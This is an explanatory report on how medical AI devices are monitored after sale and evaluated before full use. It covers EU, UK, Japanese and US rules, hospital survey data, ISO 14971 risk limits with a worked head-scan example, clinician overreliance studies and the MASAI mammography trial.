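Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to collect and analyse data on a system's performance after sale, throughout its lifetime, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring plan is part of the system's technical documentation. Under Article 26, deployers such as hospitals must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system's operation and inform the provider of risks. US device law does not give hospitals a monitoring duty of their own.

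The two laws overlap, and Article 72 allows a manufacturer to add the AI requirements to its existing plan if the result gives equivalent protection. The additions may still be substantial. Potočnik and Fujs (2025) argue in *Navigating uncharted waters* that a plan for radiology AI should detect drift in the input data, concept drift, and poorer performance for some patient groups. A plan based mainly on complaints would be unlikely to detect any of these.

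The AI Act gives little detail on how to meet its requirements. Potočnik and Fujs note that one manufacturer may base its risk management on ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, while another uses an improvised checklist for a similar product. The two may then choose different measures and limits for the same risk. There is also no standard way to measure whether a dataset represents the patients of, say, a large Berlin hospital, so it is hard to tell when those patients have become too different from the data. As of October 2025, no notified body had been appointed to audit compliance with the Act.

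Many published timetables for the EU AI Act are out of date because the EU amended it in 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment and education, by 16 months to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, the new date is August 2028, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and has applied since August 2, 2026.

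Until August 2028, a manufacturer's legal duty to monitor an AI medical device in the EU comes mainly from the MDR. A hospital that wants the AI-specific checks sooner will have to require them in its purchase contract.

### United Kingdom and Japan

In Great Britain, new regulations have required medical device manufacturers to run a post-market surveillance system with a written plan since June 2025. They cover medical devices in general and set no separate monitoring standard for AI. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), started the AI Airlock programme in 2024, in which manufacturers and officials work together on problems in testing and monitoring AI devices. British and US officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials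 eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

Japan requires the company that holds a device's marketing authorisation to collect and assess safety information after sale. But hospitals may struggle to judge whether a product is performing as expected, because manufacturers publish little about their original tests. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) examined the package inserts of all 20 AI radiology products that Japan had approved by the end of 2024. None gave the age, sex and nationality or ethnicity of the patients in tests of the software alone, and 16 gave only the number of cases. Three reported results by make of scanner or X-ray machine. For one of these, a lung-nodule detector, false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.9 per patient depending on the make. A hospital that knows only the average could mistake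 an ordinary difference between machines for a decline in the software's performance.

### How many manufacturers have a plan

Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a post-deployment surveillance plan. They cite an earlier review, and the figure appears to come from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024). Muralidharan's team read the FDA's public documents on 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, and found that 9.0% contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance.

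This finding is narrower than Dolin and colleagues' version of it, because a prospective study is only one way to monitor a device and a manufacturer could have a plan without one. The public documents are also incomplete. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that many of the FDA's decision summaries omitted the design of the study behind the clearance, and that only 6.1% of devices had any report of safety risks. Most manufacturers do not have to submit a monitoring plan, so the absence of a plan from a summary is weak evidence that the manufacturer has none. The 9% figure shows how seldom the public can see evidence of planned surveillance. The share of manufacturers that monitor their products could be much higher, and nobody has measured it.

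Inspections give more direct evidence, because officials can ask to see the plan. Potočnik and Fujs report that the Dutch Health and Youth Care Inspectorate visited 13 device manufacturers in 2023 and 2024 and found inadequate monitoring at all of them. Nearly half had no plan. Some of the others had plans that were incomplete, only partly carried out, or too broad to fit the particular device. Staff often lacked the necessary knowledge. The Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, inspected 27 manufacturers and found that 19 (70%) could not provide adequate documentation.

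All of these companies made Class I devices, and the inspections were not about AI. Most Class I manufacturers in Europe declare their own compliance without a notified body, so they may be less prepared than the makers of higher-risk AI systems. Potočnik and Fujs found no comparable evidence for Class III manufacturers. Still, the inspections show that a legal duty to monitor can go largely unmet when nobody checks. This is a reason to doubt that Article 72 will be enough by itself.

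### How many hospitals check their models

The best figures on hospitals come from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association, which added questions about machine learning in 2023. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 2,562 hospitals for 2023 and 2024, and found that about three-quarters used machine learning or other predictive models in their record systems.

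| Hospitals using predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy of all or most models | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Checked for bias | 45% | 56.9% |
| Evaluated or monitored models after launch | no figure | 58.1% |

The trend in the first two rows is encouraging, but the survey probably overstates how much hospitals check their AI. A hospital's chief information officer usually fills in the form, and nobody verifies the answers. "Checked accuracy" could mean a full study on local patients or a look at the vendor's report. Hospitals that did not respond were more often small, rural and independent. Huang and colleagues gave more weight to similar hospitals that did respond, but this cannot correct for differences the survey did not record. For example, hospitals with no interest in AI oversight may be less likely to respond.

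The share of hospitals that were unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. These hospitals do not know whom to ask about the training data or whom to tell when a model fails. Adoption grew fastest in billing (by 19.9 percentage points) and scheduling (by 14.3 points). Much of this software is probably outside medical device law, so hospitals' own checks may be the only ones it gets.

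### Who should do the monitoring

The manufacturer is the obvious candidate to monitor a model because it knows how the system works, can repair it, and can compare results from all its customers. A rare error might occur twice a year in one hospital, too seldom for anyone to recognise a pattern, but hundreds of times across the country. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, between 70% and 80% of hospitals said they used models developed by the vendor of their record system. It would be wasteful for each of them to study the same model from scratch. A manufacturer that has to pay for monitoring also has a reason to build a model that keeps working.

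Manufacturers often lack data on patients' outcomes, and they have an interest in good results. The definition of the outcome alone can make a product look better, as it did for Epic's first sepsis model. The FDA acknowledges that manufacturers cannot fully control the settings where hospitals use their devices.

Hospitals are better placed to judge how a system affects care. They choose the alarm threshold, decide how long staff can mute an alert, and can see whether anyone responds. They can also switch a system off the same day. The studies at Michigan and Mass General Brigham were possible because their researchers could compare the model's scores with what later happened to each patient.

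Those are large academic centres, however, and many hospitals have no comparable research staff. Conteh and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and identified four main gaps in US regulation: unequal capacity for AI governance, weak surveillance after sale, poor protection of equity and unclear accountability. If the law required every hospital to validate every model, small hospitals might give up useful tools or produce paperwork without doing much validation.

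A third party could offer independence and shared costs. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposed a US network of laboratories to evaluate health AI. Such a body could use the same definition of sepsis for every product and tell a small hospital how similar hospitals had fared. By pooling data, it could also reveal differences between sites that no single hospital could find, as happened with Epic's deterioration index. But an outside laboratory would depend on hospitals for data and would see little of their daily workflow. If manufacturers paid it, it would also need protection from their influence.

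The division is less clear when a hospital develops its own model. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that such models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices. The hospital would have the technical knowledge and the patients' records, but it would also be evaluating its own model.

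The three parties have complementary strengths, so sharing the monitoring among them is more convincing than giving it all to one. The manufacturer could watch inputs and software versions across all sites, and each hospital could track alerts, responses and outcomes. An independent body could compare products and help hospitals that lack staff. The main obstacle is getting verified outcomes, because hospitals pay to collect them while manufacturers need them to find and correct faults. A contract or law that requires monitoring doesn't solve this problem unless it says who supplies the data and who pays for it.

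### Solaiman's "True Lifecycle Approach"

Solaiman thinks the problem goes beyond dividing up technical tasks, because regulators concentrate on the product and largely ignore the patient. A patient may not know that AI influenced a decision, may not receive an explanation of it, and may have no clear way to seek redress. The "True Lifecycle Approach" would apply established principles of medical law, such as informed consent, confidentiality and the duty of care, from the first research to use at the bedside.

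The proposal would change each of the three phases. During research and development, teams would follow guidelines and obtain certification, because the standards they use today are often unclear. At market approval, regulators would keep the existing system for medical devices but adapt it to AI, including software that changes as it learns. Once the AI is in use, hospitals would work within a consistent legal framework instead of each inventing its own. Solaiman notes that most hospitals and developers have no internal committee to assess AI.

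Solaiman's proposal draws on rules from Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Each country has made progress on parts of the lifecycle, and the proposal combines these developments into one model. The combination is therefore untested, and Solaiman accepts that policymakers may reject it.

The approach's main strength is that it covers the periods before and after a regulator's decision. A hospital's duty of care does not depend on whether the FDA classes its software as a device, so the approach could also cover tools that device law excludes. Solaiman also argues that the core principles of medical law are much the same everywhere, which would make the model usable in many countries. Their application varies, however. For example, consent is more individual in Western countries and often involves the family in China and the Middle East. A practical difficulty is that a principle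 such as the duty of care does not specify how many missed cases are too many, so someone still has to turn it into a number that staff can measure.

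## Turning possible harms into measurable limits

Medical device manufacturers usually turn a general duty of care into a numerical limit by following the risk-management standard ISO 14971. The standard describes a process and leaves the acceptable level of risk to the manufacturer's own policy. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), which reproduces ISO's own guidance, explains each step. In June 2026, ISO added a companion for machine learning, but it does not cover large language models or other generative AI (ISO, 2026).

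### The steps of a harm analysis

A hypothetical tool checks head scans for bleeding inside the skull. It moves the scans it flags to the front of the queue, and a radiologist still reads every scan.

The analysis starts with the intended use. The team then lists foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour. For example, radiologists might hurry through unflagged scans, or an emergency department might send patients home because no flag appeared. Such misuse still needs analysis when the manual warns against it. In the guidance's example, the manufacturer of a single-use device had to analyse the risk of reuse because some users were likely to reuse the device even though they understood the warning.

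Next the team traces how a fault could reach a patient, using three terms.

| Term | Meaning | Head-scan tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A possible source of harm | The tool does not flag a scan that shows a bleed |
| Hazardous situation | A person's exposure to the hazard | The radiologist also misses the bleed, or reads the scan too late |
| Harm | Injury or damage to health | The patient dies or is disabled because treatment came late |

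Diagnostic software rarely injures anyone directly, so most of its hazards are wrong, late or missing information. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, suggests in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) that teams also count a loss of effectiveness as harm. Bias that makes decisions worse would then count as harm even if nobody could identify an injured patient.

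The team gives each harm a severity and a probability. One scale in the guidance has five levels of severity, from temporary discomfort to death, and five of probability, from less than one in a million to at least one in a thousand. The probability of harm is the chance that the hazardous situation occurs multiplied by the chance that it then leads to harm. In the guidance's example of a damaged wire, four independent events must all occur before a user is exposed to live voltage, and their combined probability is 1 in 100,000. The chance that the exposed user dies is 1 in 1,000, so the probability of death is 1 in 100 million.

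If a risk is too high, the team looks for controls in a fixed order. Safer design comes first, such as training the model on scans from more makes of scanner. Protective measures come next, such as a message that the image is too poor to analyse. Warnings and training for users come last because they are generally the least effective. The team checks that each control works and has not created a new risk, then judges the remaining risk by the same criteria as before. If the risk is still too high and further control is not practicable, the manufacturer may argue that the medical benefit outweighs it, but may not count commercial advantages.

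The machine-learning companion adds a table of typical hazards, sequences of events and possible controls. The table's 15 rows include poor data, bias and excessive trust by users, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026).

### When nobody can estimate the probability

Electrical parts wear out at random, so engineers can count failures and estimate a rate. Software faults are systematic, meaning they stay hidden until a particular combination of inputs occurs and then cause a failure every time. No agreed method exists for estimating how often that will happen. IMDRF therefore suggests setting the probability of software failure to 1 and, where possible, estimating the probability of the other events leading to harm. If a team cannot estimate the probability of harm, the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance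 is to judge the risk by severity alone.

Machine learning is a partial exception, because a test can measure the share of bleeds that a tool misses. But a hospital cannot use that test to work out how likely the share is to rise when it buys a new scanner. Setting the probability to 1 means assuming that the tool will miss bleeds and asking what happens next, which depends on how independently the tool acts and whether anyone can correct it.

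IMDRF distinguishes four degrees of independence. An autonomous system affects care without a user's intervention, and a conditionally autonomous one does so only for certain results. A supervised system acts without approval, but a user can stop it. A non-autonomous system only informs the user's decision. One product can protect against some errors better than others. In IMDRF's example, software searches patient records for early signs of diabetes and shows clinicians only the patients above a threshold. Clinicians can reject a false alarm, but they don't see patients the software wrongly left out.

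Doctors are also more likely to correct an error if the result looks wrong. The guidance for laboratory tests covers whether a false result would still seem believable and whether doctors could check it another way. Both questions also apply to head scans. A missing flag might make doctors suspicious if the patient is unconscious after a fall, but probably not if the patient has only a headache.

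### From missed bleeds to a minimum sensitivity

Suppose the head-scan tool reads 20,000 scans a year and 5% of them show a bleed, which makes 1,000 bleeds. The number that neither the tool nor a radiologist finds in time is:

undetected bleeds = 1,000 × (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − share of the tool's misses that radiologists catch)

| Sensitivity | Bleeds the tool misses | Share radiologists catch | Undetected bleeds |
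|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 60% | 80 |

The tool misses twice as many bleeds in the last row as in the first, but four times as many misses reach patients because the radiologists have also become less watchful.

If the hospital will tolerate at most 30 undetected bleeds a year and radiologists catch 80% of the tool's misses, the tool may miss no more than 150 a year, so its sensitivity must be at least 0.85. The limit of 30 is a criterion for acceptable risk, while 0.85 is an acceptance criterion for the device. ISO's companion distinguishes the two, and a team that records only the second can forget that it was derived from a limit on harm to patients.

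The figure of 30 does not come from any standard. One defensible starting point is the number of bleeds that radiologists missed or found late before the hospital had the tool. The formula leaves out bleeds that the tool flagged but a radiologist dismissed, and a fair comparison would include them.

The minimum sensitivity is only as reliable as the assumption about how many of the tool's misses radiologists catch. If they catch 60%, the tool needs a sensitivity of 0.925 to stay within the limit. If that share is unknown, the hospital can follow the guidance's cautious rule of setting an unknown probability to 1, which here means assuming that radiologists catch none of the missed bleeds. The tool would then need a sensitivity of 0.97.

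### Warning and stop levels

A single limit gives staff no time to investigate before patients are at unacceptable risk. A hospital can add a warning level, at which someone must find out what has changed. It can keep the limit as the stop level, at which someone must switch the tool off or restrict it. The table assumes a specificity of 0.95, which gives 950 false alarms a year.

| Measure | Expected | Warning level | Stop level | Owner |
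|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | below 0.88 | below 0.85 | Head of radiology |
| Share of misses that radiologists catch | 80% | below 75% | below 70% | Head of radiology |
| Undetected bleeds a year | 20 | above 25 | above 30 | Medical director |
| False alarms a day | 2.6 | above 4 | above 5 | Radiology manager |

The third row is necessary because the first two measures can both worsen without either reaching its stop level. For example, if sensitivity is 0.86 and radiologists catch 72% of the misses, about 39 bleeds a year go undetected. The warning level must be far enough from the stop level to leave time for an investigation, and the hospital needs a statistical test to tell a real change from chance.

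The owner should be a named person with a deputy and the authority to act without waiting for a committee. Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, warn that nobody is accountable when everyone shares responsibility. They recommend tying each tolerance to an action chosen in advance, such as closer review, recalibration or a return to the previous version. They have not validated their conceptual templates, but a hospital can adapt the principle with few resources. Under the ISO companion, manufacturers should also define triggers for retraining and for returning to an earlier version, according to NSF. It does not specify how much drift should set them off.

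False alarms need their own limit because a manufacturer can raise sensitivity by flagging more scans. Missed cases and false alarms do unequal harm. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false sepsis alert takes up nursing time and leads to unnecessary antibiotics, while a patient whose sepsis is missed may die. In the head-scan queue, a false alarm delays another patient's scan and gives radiologists a reason to take the next flag less seriously. At five false alarms a day, about two flags in three would be false if sensitivity were still 0.90. The right limit depends on how many interruptions the department can handle, so a night shift with one radiologist may need a lower limit.

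### Limits for subgroups

A tool can meet its average target while failing one group of patients. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 bleeds appear on scans from an old machine. The tool finds 60 of these and 840 of the other 900, so its overall sensitivity is still 0.90. If radiologists catch 80% of the misses in each group, 8 of the 100 bleeds scanned on the old machine go undetected, compared with 12 of the other 900, which makes a bleed six times as likely to go undetected if it was scanned on the old machine.

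Ardic and Dinc recommend choosing subgroups in advance, with a minimum number of cases and a planned response for each. The subgroups include technical ones, such as the make of scanner, as well as age, sex and other illnesses. The hospital could apply the same floor of 0.85 to every subgroup that is large enough.

Many groups will be too small for that. If the true sensitivity in a group is 0.85 and the group has 100 bleeds in a year, the measured figure will usually fall between 0.78 and 0.92. Ignoring groups below the minimum size would leave out the patients the developer probably knew least about. For these groups, the hospital can combine its results with those of other hospitals or have an expert examine each missed bleed.

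### Limits set too late, and misses that stay hidden

ISO's final draft of the companion advises manufacturers to set acceptance criteria at the start of development, so that test results don't influence them. Suppose the head-scan tool scores 0.83 in its evaluation study and the team then lowers the floor to 0.82. The new floor allows 36 undetected bleeds a year, although nobody decided that 36 were tolerable. A team that chooses its subgroups after seeing the results can also leave out the one that fails. Recording the limits and subgroups in a document that is signed and dated before the study begins makes such changes visible. A hospital should still be able to tighten a limit when it discovers a new harm.

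A limit can also fail because the hospital does not see all the misses. If staff calculate sensitivity only from the bleeds that somebody found, they overestimate it, and less careful human review makes the overestimate larger. In the worst case in the earlier table, the tool's true sensitivity is 0.80 and radiologists catch 60% of the misses. The tool flags 800 bleeds a year and radiologists find another 120, so the apparent sensitivity is 800 out of 920, or 0.87. That triggers a warning but stays above the stop level, even though 80 bleeds a year go undetected.

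### How often clinicians correct a wrong AI

The assumption that radiologists catch 80% of the tool's misses therefore needs evidence, and experiments on overreliance give reason to doubt it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

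| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If radiologists caught only 45% of the head-scan tool's misses, 55 bleeds a year would go undetected even at a sensitivity of 0.90. The experiment does not justify using that figure as a forecast, because its AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, and because a wrong rating on the screen may sway a radiologist more than a missing flag does.

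Other studies find the same tendency in different tasks. Clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after researchers had told them that the AI system was unreliable, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees in breast imaging changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of the cases that they had classified correctly. A hospital that checked only their classifications would have missed these changes.

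Asking staff how much they trust the tool is a poor substitute for watching what they do. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the software was right and in 40.0% when it was wrong, and their confidence did not track the software's accuracy. Some of the difference between those two rates may reflect harder cases, which could mislead both clinicians and software.

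Not all clinicians over-rely on AI. The nurses' study contrasts its result with that of a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, counted ten that described overreliance or related biases, while in others clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing an error. A hospital also cannot solve the problem by limiting the tool to senior staff, because junior readers are the most easily misled but can also gain the most from correct advice, as *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes.

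Because the results vary so much with the task and the users, a hospital has to measure its own staff. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how often a correct first decision became an incorrect final one. This method does not work well for the head-scan tool, because a scan's position in the queue reveals the flag before the radiologist forms an opinion. The hospital could instead ask a second radiologist, who does not know what the tool or the first reader found, to re-read a random sample of unflagged scans.

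This takes a lot of the second radiologist's time. With the invented figures, only about one unflagged scan in 180 contains a bleed, so the second radiologist would have to re-read about 3,600 scans to find 20 bleeds. If the first reader had caught 16 of those 20, the true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Hospitals that use the same tool could pool their re-readings to narrow this range, but they would have to assume that their radiologists respond to the tool in much the same way.

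## Evaluation studies before full use

Once a hospital has set its limits, it needs evidence that the system will stay within them. Researchers can choose from the five kinds of study in the table. Those lower down generally cost more and take longer, but only a trial can reliably show whether patients do better.

| Study | What it can show | What it cannot show | Reporting guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
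| Retrospective test on past records | Whether the system can do the task | Whether it will do as well on other patients | TRIPOD+AI |
| External validation at new sites | Whether its accuracy carries over | Whether it copes with live data | TRIPOD+AI |
| Silent running | Accuracy and reliability on the hospital's daily cases | How staff respond to the output | TRIPOD+AI for the accuracy results |
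| Small supervised clinical study | How clinicians use the output and what goes wrong | Whether patients do better, unless the effect is very large | DECIDE-AI |
| Randomised or stepped trial | Whether using the system changes patients' outcomes | Whether a later version or another hospital would get the same result | CONSORT-AI |

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the system, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. In a stepped trial, wards or hospitals start using the system one after another in random order. This design suits alarms that a ward cannot switch on for one patient and off for the next, but researchers must then separate the system's effect from other changes over the same period.

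Reporting guidelines are checklists of what researchers should disclose. TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models, and DECIDE-AI covers the early clinical evaluation of decision-support systems (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*). CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials, and studies of diagnostic accuracy often follow an older checklist, STARD. A study can satisfy every item on a checklist and still have tested the wrong patients, but a complete report lets readers see the mistake.

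### Past records and new sites

In a typical retrospective test, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on earlier screening mammograms from 429 women in Sweden whose cancer was found between screening rounds. Two radiologists checked whether the system had marked the right place. The researchers already knew who had cancer, so they did not have to wait years for outcomes. But every woman in the sample had cancer, so the study could not measure false alarms. It also could not show whether a radiologist who saw the mark would have acted on it.

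*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) reports an external validation of the program hChestXR on X-rays from 940 adults at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. At the manufacturer's alert threshold, the program found 91% of fractures but only 64% of cases of atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue).

These figures depend on what the researchers counted as a case. They confirmed each abnormality on a CT scan, then counted it only if a radiologist could reasonably have seen it on the X-ray. Sensitivity would almost certainly have been lower if they had counted every abnormality on the CT scans. They also included only patients whose doctors had ordered a CT scan. Such patients are more likely to be ill than most people who have a chest X-ray, so the study's PPVs do not apply to routine use.

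Basar and colleagues had only yes-or-no results from the program, so they could not calculate an AUROC or test whether another threshold would work better. A hospital that wants to choose its own threshold should get access to the underlying scores before it buys the program.

### Silent running

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as testing a model prospectively in its intended setting without affecting patient care. It adds that this phase has received less attention than laboratory development or formal clinical studies.

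Running a system on live data can reveal failures that tests on archived data miss. PACS-AI is an open-source platform that lets hospitals run imaging AI on their own computers. At the Montreal Heart Institute, three models on the platform analyse angiograms, X-ray films of the heart's arteries. Kadoury and colleagues, who include the platform's developers, report that the models completed 515 of 607 jobs in June and July 2026. The other 92 all failed because the platform had retrieved a study without the type of images the model needed. Researchers usually leave such studies out when they assemble a test set from an archive, so their results don't show how often the system will fail to produce a result.

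Hiding the output also protects the outcome data. If doctors see a sepsis alert, they may order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders help determine whether the patient counts as a case under the Sepsis-3 definition, so a false alert could end up being counted as correct.

A silent trial does not fix a poorly defined outcome. *The silent trial* describes a model that used ultrasound images to identify blocked kidneys in infants and young children. The researchers counted a kidney as blocked if the child had surgery. Surgery depends partly on the patient's preferences and the surgeon's judgement, so the study measured how well the model agreed with the decision to operate as well as how well it detected disease. According to the paper, a hospital running a silent trial needs enough patients, people who can assess the model, storage for the data, and a clinician who will find the money and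 argue for the project.

Silent trials do not yet have their own established guideline. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduced Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration on local evaluation, in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. The project is now developing guidance, and its leader, McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

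### Small supervised studies

In a small supervised study, clinicians see the output and researchers can watch for misread results, delays and unsafe workarounds. DeepRV, one of the models in Montreal, estimates from an angiogram whether the right side of the heart is pumping poorly. Kadoury and colleagues report a prospective study of 82 patients with a severe type of heart attack. With the model's help, cardiologists' accuracy rose from 72.1% to 77.6% and medical students' from 43.5% to 64.0%. Results typically arrived in about five seconds, fast enough to use during the procedure.

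Such a study is too small to settle how accurate the model is. The AUROC in these 82 patients was 0.83, but Kadoury and colleagues also list 0.65 for this type of heart attack overall, so 0.83 may be too high. The study measured whether readers judged the heart's function correctly, not whether patients recovered better.

### How many scans a validation study needs

Researchers can plan the size of a validation study with a standard approximation. If p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error they will accept on either side, the number of positive cases for a 95% confidence interval is:

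n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

The head-scan tool from the previous section has an expected sensitivity of 0.90. It reads 20,000 scans a year, and 5% of them show a bleed, so the hospital needs about 20 scans to get one positive case.

| Margin of error | Scans with a bleed | All scans | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 139 | 2,780 | about 7 weeks |
| 3 percentage points | 385 | 7,700 | about 20 weeks |

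Whether the smaller study is enough depends on the decision it has to support. The hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 0.85. If the tool finds 125 of 139 bleeds, the confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.95, so its lower end is about equal to the required minimum. Even if the true sensitivity is 0.90, a study with 139 bleeds has at most a 50% chance of showing that the tool exceeds 0.85. With 385 bleeds, the chance is above 80%.

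Measuring specificity requires no extra scans, because the smaller study would already include 2,641 scans without a bleed, enough to estimate a specificity of 0.95 to within one percentage point.

Subgroups are much harder to study. Scans from the hospital's old machine show only 100 bleeds a year, so collecting 139 of them would take almost 17 months. The hospital could instead pick known bleeds from its archive, but the archive identifies only those that somebody found, and these are probably easier for the tool to find too.

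In the chest X-ray study, the program's sensitivity for pneumothorax (air around the lung) was 90%, but only 21 patients had the condition, so the interval was wide, from 71% to 97%. Sensitivity for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) was 84%, with a narrower interval of 79% to 89% because there were 197 cases. The data do not establish that the program was better at finding a pneumothorax, although a buyer who compared only the two sensitivities would conclude that it was. The interval for pneumothorax is lopsided because Basar and colleagues used a method suited to small samples. The planning formula above becomes unreliable with so few cases.

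### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI in Sweden's public breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, with marks from the software to help them.

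The main risk was that one radiologist would miss cancers that a second would have caught. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as the primary outcome, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers would count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers.

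An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women checked that cancer detection had not fallen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports detection rates of 6.1 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The table combines the later detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

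| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI-supported reading than with standard reading. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading narrowly met the test's 20% margin. The trial is therefore evidence that the scheme is not much worse on this outcome, but it does not establish that the scheme prevents interval cancers. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, which is a strong reason to adopt the scheme even if it is only as safe as standard reading.

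Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening, so it adds little separate evidence that the AI group had fewer missed cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening instead of 5.0 would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

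Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening round. Some would have been found later, perhaps when they were harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But a small cancer that has not spread could be a dangerous one caught early or a harmless one. Results from later screening rounds, and eventually deaths from breast cancer, would be better evidence.

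The software has also been updated since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%, so more of them would have gone to two radiologists. For interval cancers, the share was almost unchanged, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The upgrade probably does not make the scheme less safe, but it does not seem to help with the cancers that radiologists miss.

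### How rare such trials are

Few AI devices have evidence of this kind. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All authorised AI devices | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
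| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient-centred outcomes evaluated | 3 | 0.2% |

The main outcome in 28 of the 34 trials was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure, rather than a patient-centred outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Radiology had 1,059 devices but only three linked trials. Only nine of the 34 trials reported results by subgroup, and pregnant women and children were often ineligible. The researchers classified four of the studies as retrospective.

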